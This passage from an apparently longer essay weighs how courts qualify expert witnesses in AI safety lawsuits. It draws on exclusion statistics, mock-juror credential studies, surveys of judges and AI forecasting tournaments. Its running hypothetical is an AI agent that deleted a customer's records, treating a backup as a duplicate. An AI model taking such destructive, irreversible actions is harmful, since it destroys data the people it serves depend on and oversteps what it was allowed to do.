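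The developer would reply that the customer can use the essay without calling its author. In an American court, the customer could offer it simply to show that somebody had given the warning, and the court would not have to accept that the warning was correct or the writer an expert. But somebody still has to trace the history of such warnings for the jury, as the philosopher might, and a person who has followed the discussion for fifteen years may know it better than a professor. If he can show how he selected and read the material, as Barbara Forrest did in the Dover case, a judge could reasonably admit him as an expert on that history only.

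His own estimate of the probability needs separate support. A writer who has predicted hundreds of disasters will have predicted some that happened, so a single accurate essay is weak evidence of how often he is right. If he wants to tell the court that the chance of such a deletion was 1 in 50, he will need to explain the method that produced the number and provide a scored list of his earlier forecasts. The list should include his failures, because the developer's lawyer will have read the whole archive.

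## What studies show about credentials, exclusion and accuracy

Courts have ruled on too few AI safety witnesses for a statistical study. But researchers have tallied the reasons judges exclude other experts, tested whether credentials influence jurors, and checked whether people who work on AI predict its progress better than outsiders do.

### How often qualifications are the problem

The studies disagree about how often experts fail for lack of qualifications. The highest figure comes from Krafka, Dunn and colleagues (2002), in *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony*. In November 1998 they asked every active federal trial judge about the last civil trial the judge had held with expert testimony, and received 303 usable replies, a response rate of 51%. The judges had limited or excluded some of the testimony in 41% of the trials, compared with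 25% in a similar survey in 1991. They could give several reasons for doing so:

- The testimony was not relevant (47%).
- The witness was not qualified (42%).
- The testimony would not help the judge or jury (40%).
- The facts or data were unreliable (22%).
- The principles and methods were unreliable (18%).

Multiplying 41% by 42% suggests that judges restricted an expert at least partly because of qualifications in about 17% of the trials. The same calculation for 1991 gives 9%.

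Courts seem to exclude financial experts mostly for reasons other than their qualifications. The accountancy firm PwC has counted challenges to these experts for years. *Challenges to Expert Appraisers in Valuation Proceedings* (2022), a post on the legal blog New York Business Divorce, reports that in 3,342 such challenges, most exclusions were for unreliability, with relevance and qualifications "a distant second and third". Another legal blog, 717 Madison Place, adds that the most common reliability problem was a lack of sufficient facts or data.

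The consultancy CRA found much the same among experts on patent damages. In CRA's *Recent trends in Rule 702 decisions*, judges ruled on reliability or relevance in 85% of 150 decisions from 2022, and on qualifications in only 9%. The 2021 figures were 72% and 8%. These figures measure how often judges ruled on each subject, not how often they ruled against the expert.

Part of the difference probably comes from who the witnesses were. An accountant or economist who testifies about money usually has a licence or a doctorate, so the other side gains little by attacking their credentials. More than 40% of the experts in the 1998 trials were medical or mental health specialists, and a doctor can easily stray outside their specialty. The survey also predates *Kumho Tire* and left out cases that never reached a trial with expert testimony because the judge had excluded every expert.

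AI safety witnesses have much more varied backgrounds than accountants do, so the low figures for financial experts shouldn't reassure a self-taught researcher.

### What counts as an exclusion

*Judicial Treatment of Daubert Motions* (Cooper, 2015), the largest general count, covers 2,127 rulings from 2003 to 2014 on attempts to exclude experts from federal civil cases. Defendants made 71% of the attempts. Judges granted at least part of defendants' requests 50% of the time and at least part of plaintiffs' requests 40% of the time. They granted the whole request 25% of the time for defendants and 18% for plaintiffs. The sample included experts on bass fishing, taekwondo and philosophy, but had no category for AI.

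Exclusion rates can vary considerably with the counting method. *A Detailed Study of Court Decisions on Admissibility*, by Sundararaman and Tyler, reports an exclusion rate of 24% for damages experts in intellectual property cases from 2015 to 2020. CRA's yearly rates for patent damages experts, a similar group, have mostly been between 40% and 50%. CRA counts an expert as excluded if the judge bars any part of the testimony. Sundararaman and Tyler found nearly 1,300 decisions in about 400 court orders, so they apparently counted each objection separately. If a judge upheld one of three objections to an expert's testimony, CRA would count the expert as excluded, while Sundararaman and Tyler would apparently count one exclusion in three decisions. A partial exclusion may still allow a witness to give most of the planned testimony, as happened with Stuart Russell in *Musk v. Altman*.

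### Whether stricter rules changed the results

In a RAND study, *Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence in Federal Civil Cases*, Dixon and Gill (2002) examined federal trial court opinions from 1980 to 1999. Before *Daubert*, judges excluded roughly half of the expert evidence that a party challenged. That share rose to as much as 70% a few years after the ruling, then fell. Dixon and Gill inferred that lawyers had responded to the stricter standard by offering better evidence.

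Dixon said in *Judges exclude expert testimony* (Badertscher, 2002) that it was unclear whether the tighter standards had improved matters in the courtroom, or even whether *Daubert* had caused them. The sample also consisted of written opinions about disputed evidence, so it could not include experts whom lawyers had stopped calling. In South Carolina's federal court, plaintiffs retained an average of 3.2 experts per case in 1991–92 and 2.1 in 2005–06, while the number retained by defendants did not change significantly. Plaintiffs may have dropped weak experts, or good ones who had become too expensive to defend.

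Studies of exclusion rates since the 2023 amendment to Rule 702 cover little besides patent cases. According to CRA's *Patent damages* (2025), judges excluded at least part of the expert's testimony in 46% of 159 decisions in 2024, up from about 41% of 165 decisions in 2023. Chance alone could easily produce a five-point difference in samples of this size. CRA concluded that the amendment had made no material difference.

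Mickus, Gray and colleagues argue in *Amended Rule 702 in 2025–26* that the amendment has succeeded, because arguably ten federal appeal courts now apply it as the rule-makers intended. They surveyed decisions but did not calculate rates, and one of them had worked to get the amendment adopted. Both accounts could be right. CRA's figures stop at the end of 2024, before *Engilis* and the appeal ruling in *EcoFactor*. An exclusion rate can also stay level under a stricter rule if lawyers adapt to it, as they seem to have done after *Daubert*.

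### An experiment with 54 mock jurors

*Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) is the best-known test of whether credentials sway jurors. The three psychologists showed 54 people recruited around Princeton, New Jersey, an hour-long video of a fictitious trial in which a worker blamed his cancer on PCBs, the chemicals at issue in *Joiner*. One scientist testified for each side.

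The experimenters varied the credentials and language of the plaintiff's scientist. In some versions he had degrees from famous universities, had published 45 articles on cancer and edited a journal. In others he had studied at obscure institutions and published much less. He gave the same evidence in plain or technical language, saying "liver disease" to some jurors and "hepatomegaly" to others.

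When the expert used technical language, 91% of jurors found for the plaintiff if his credentials were impressive and 64% if they were modest. When he spoke plainly, the figures were 64% and 83%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Cooper and colleagues concluded that jurors judge testimony by its content when they can follow it and rely on credentials when they cannot.

This is plausible, but the verdicts are weak evidence for it because each version had only 12 to 16 jurors. The paper reports a 0.001 probability that the gap between 91% and 64% arose by chance, but a recalculation from the group sizes gives about 0.18, which is too high for most researchers to treat the gap as a finding. The jurors' estimates of how likely PCBs were to have caused the cancer are stronger evidence. When the testimony was technical, those estimates averaged 96% for the scientist with impressive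 credentials and 49% for the other.

The experiment also left out much of a real trial, including cross-examination of the scientists and jury deliberation. Cooper and colleagues thought that jurors who deliberated might realise they had been relying on a CV, or might talk each other into relying on it. Both scientists were professors, and even the one with modest credentials had a doctorate, so the study provides only limited evidence of how jurors would treat a professor and a researcher who had studied music.

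In 2000 Joel Cooper and Isaac Neuhaus found that mock jurors disliked and disbelieved experts who earned high fees and testified often, especially when the testimony was complex. Jurors who can't follow an expert may therefore use clues other than credentials, some of which count against eminent experts. For a 2003 study, Sanja Kutnjak Ivković and Valerie Hans interviewed jurors from seven real civil trials and found that they had considered both the witness and the testimony. Jurors may not know what influenced them, but these had heard cross-examination and deliberated together.

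The lesson for a self-taught witness in the deleted-records case is to speak plainly. She could tell the jury that the agent "treated the backup as another duplicate" and keep machine-learning terms for her written report. The developer's professor has less reason to avoid technical language.

### Whether judges do better

In *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges about the *Daubert* factors. Most supported the judge's role as gatekeeper and found the factors useful. But when asked how they would apply the factors, only about one judge in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability (whether evidence could prove a theory wrong), and about as few understood error rates. Judges did much better on peer review and general acceptance, which they can check without understanding the science.

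Few of the federal judges who answered the 1998 survey seem to have used the harder factors, such as error rates and falsifiability. Krafka and colleagues report that problems with either of these played a part in fewer than 2% of the cases in which the judges excluded testimony.

An experiment published in 2000 by Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff suggests that this weakness affects decisions. They gave 144 Florida judges a description of a psychological study that one side wanted to use in a harassment case. Some judges read about a sound study and others about one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws made no significant difference to whether the judges would admit the study. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* reaches a similar conclusion about judges, lawyers and jurors, and says that cross-examination and an opposing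 expert only sometimes help jurors see flaws.

These studies are more than twenty years old, and judges have had more training since. But an AI case will depend heavily on error rates, such as how often an agent deletes backups in repeated runs and how often the missing test would have caught it. A judge who can't assess those figures may rely on the witness's university instead, though none of the studies tested whether judges do that.

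### Experts and forecasters on the future of AI

Credentials would be a reasonable shortcut if they showed who was right. The closest evidence on AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events. Between June and October 2022, it ran a forecasting tournament for 80 experts on AI, biological weapons, nuclear war and other dangers, and 89 "superforecasters", people who had scored unusually well in earlier contests. Participants made predictions, explained them to each other and could then revise them.

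Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of argument did little to close the gap. Nobody can score those forecasts, and the judge in *Musk v. Altman* kept forecasts of that kind from the jury.

In 2025 the institute checked the predictions it could score, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all subjects, but the experts did better on four questions about AI progress. The figures below show the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

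| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. This is some evidence that knowing the field helps. But both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the four questions were closely related, so anyone who underestimated AI in general would have done badly on all of them. The tournament provides no direct evidence about degrees, because it compared people who worked in a field with people who were good at forecasting, rather than researchers with and without doctorates.

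Accuracy on the short-term questions was also unrelated to how worried people were about extinction. A court therefore could not use a witness's record of predicting benchmark scores to decide whether to believe their forecast of a catastrophe.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed less in the institute's more recent panel, which it polled in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June, reports their forecasts of when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. This agreement does not show that either group is right, and it may be decades before anybody can check.

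### What a forecasting record could tell a court

Forecasting accuracy has little bearing on question (a), what made the model delete the records. Someone could predict benchmark scores well by extending the line on a graph, without knowing how a model turns an instruction into a command, and an engineer who can find the fault in an afternoon may be bad at predicting what AI will do in five years. Forecasting accuracy also has little bearing on question (b), what careful developers did, because that question is about the past, and a witness answers it from records or from having been there.

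It matters more for question (c), how likely the harm looked beforehand. A superforecaster with hundreds of scored predictions might qualify as an expert on estimating probabilities, since Rule 702 accepts "skill" as a qualification, but someone else would have to explain what AI agents do.

The developer's lawyer could also cite the tournament, arguing that a company is hardly careless for failing to expect something that happened when experts had given it only an 8.6% chance. But an unlikely event can still be worth guarding against. Under the Learned Hand formula, even the superforecasters' 2.3% would justify spending up to $230,000 to prevent a $10 million loss.

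### Strict about reasoning, generous about background

This evidence favours setting a low bar for qualifying experts and then examining their reasoning strictly. If jurors rely on credentials when they cannot follow the testimony, an eminent witness who is wrong is more dangerous than a less eminent one who is wrong. A rule that admitted only people with doctorates would not exclude the eminent witness, and might make jurors trust him more.

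Judges also seem to worry more about partisanship than about competence. Krafka and colleagues asked them to rate the frequency of various problems from 1 (very infrequent) to 5 (very frequent). Experts who became advocates for the side that hired them ranked first, at 3.69, and a gap in competence between opposing experts ranked fifth, at 2.67. A degree requirement would not make anyone less partisan, and in AI safety it could exclude independent researchers but not the developers' own staff.

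The best argument for strict credentials is that judges can apply them. If only one judge in twenty understands falsifiability, most judges may be unable to examine an expert's reasoning. But a degree is a poor substitute for that examination when nobody has shown that people with degrees are more likely to be right about AI agents. Judges could get help with the reasoning, for example from a court-appointed expert, but 74% of those in the 1998 survey said they did not appoint experts at all.

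Appeals provide a little evidence about whether trial judges more often wrongly exclude experts or wrongly admit them. In 103 appeals over financial experts, counted by PwC and reported by New York Business Divorce, appeal courts reversed 31% of the rulings that had excluded an expert and 12% of those that had admitted one. Losing parties choose which rulings to appeal, so these are not true error rates. A better test would be to check how many of the experts whom judges excluded years ago were later proved right by research, but none of these studies did that.
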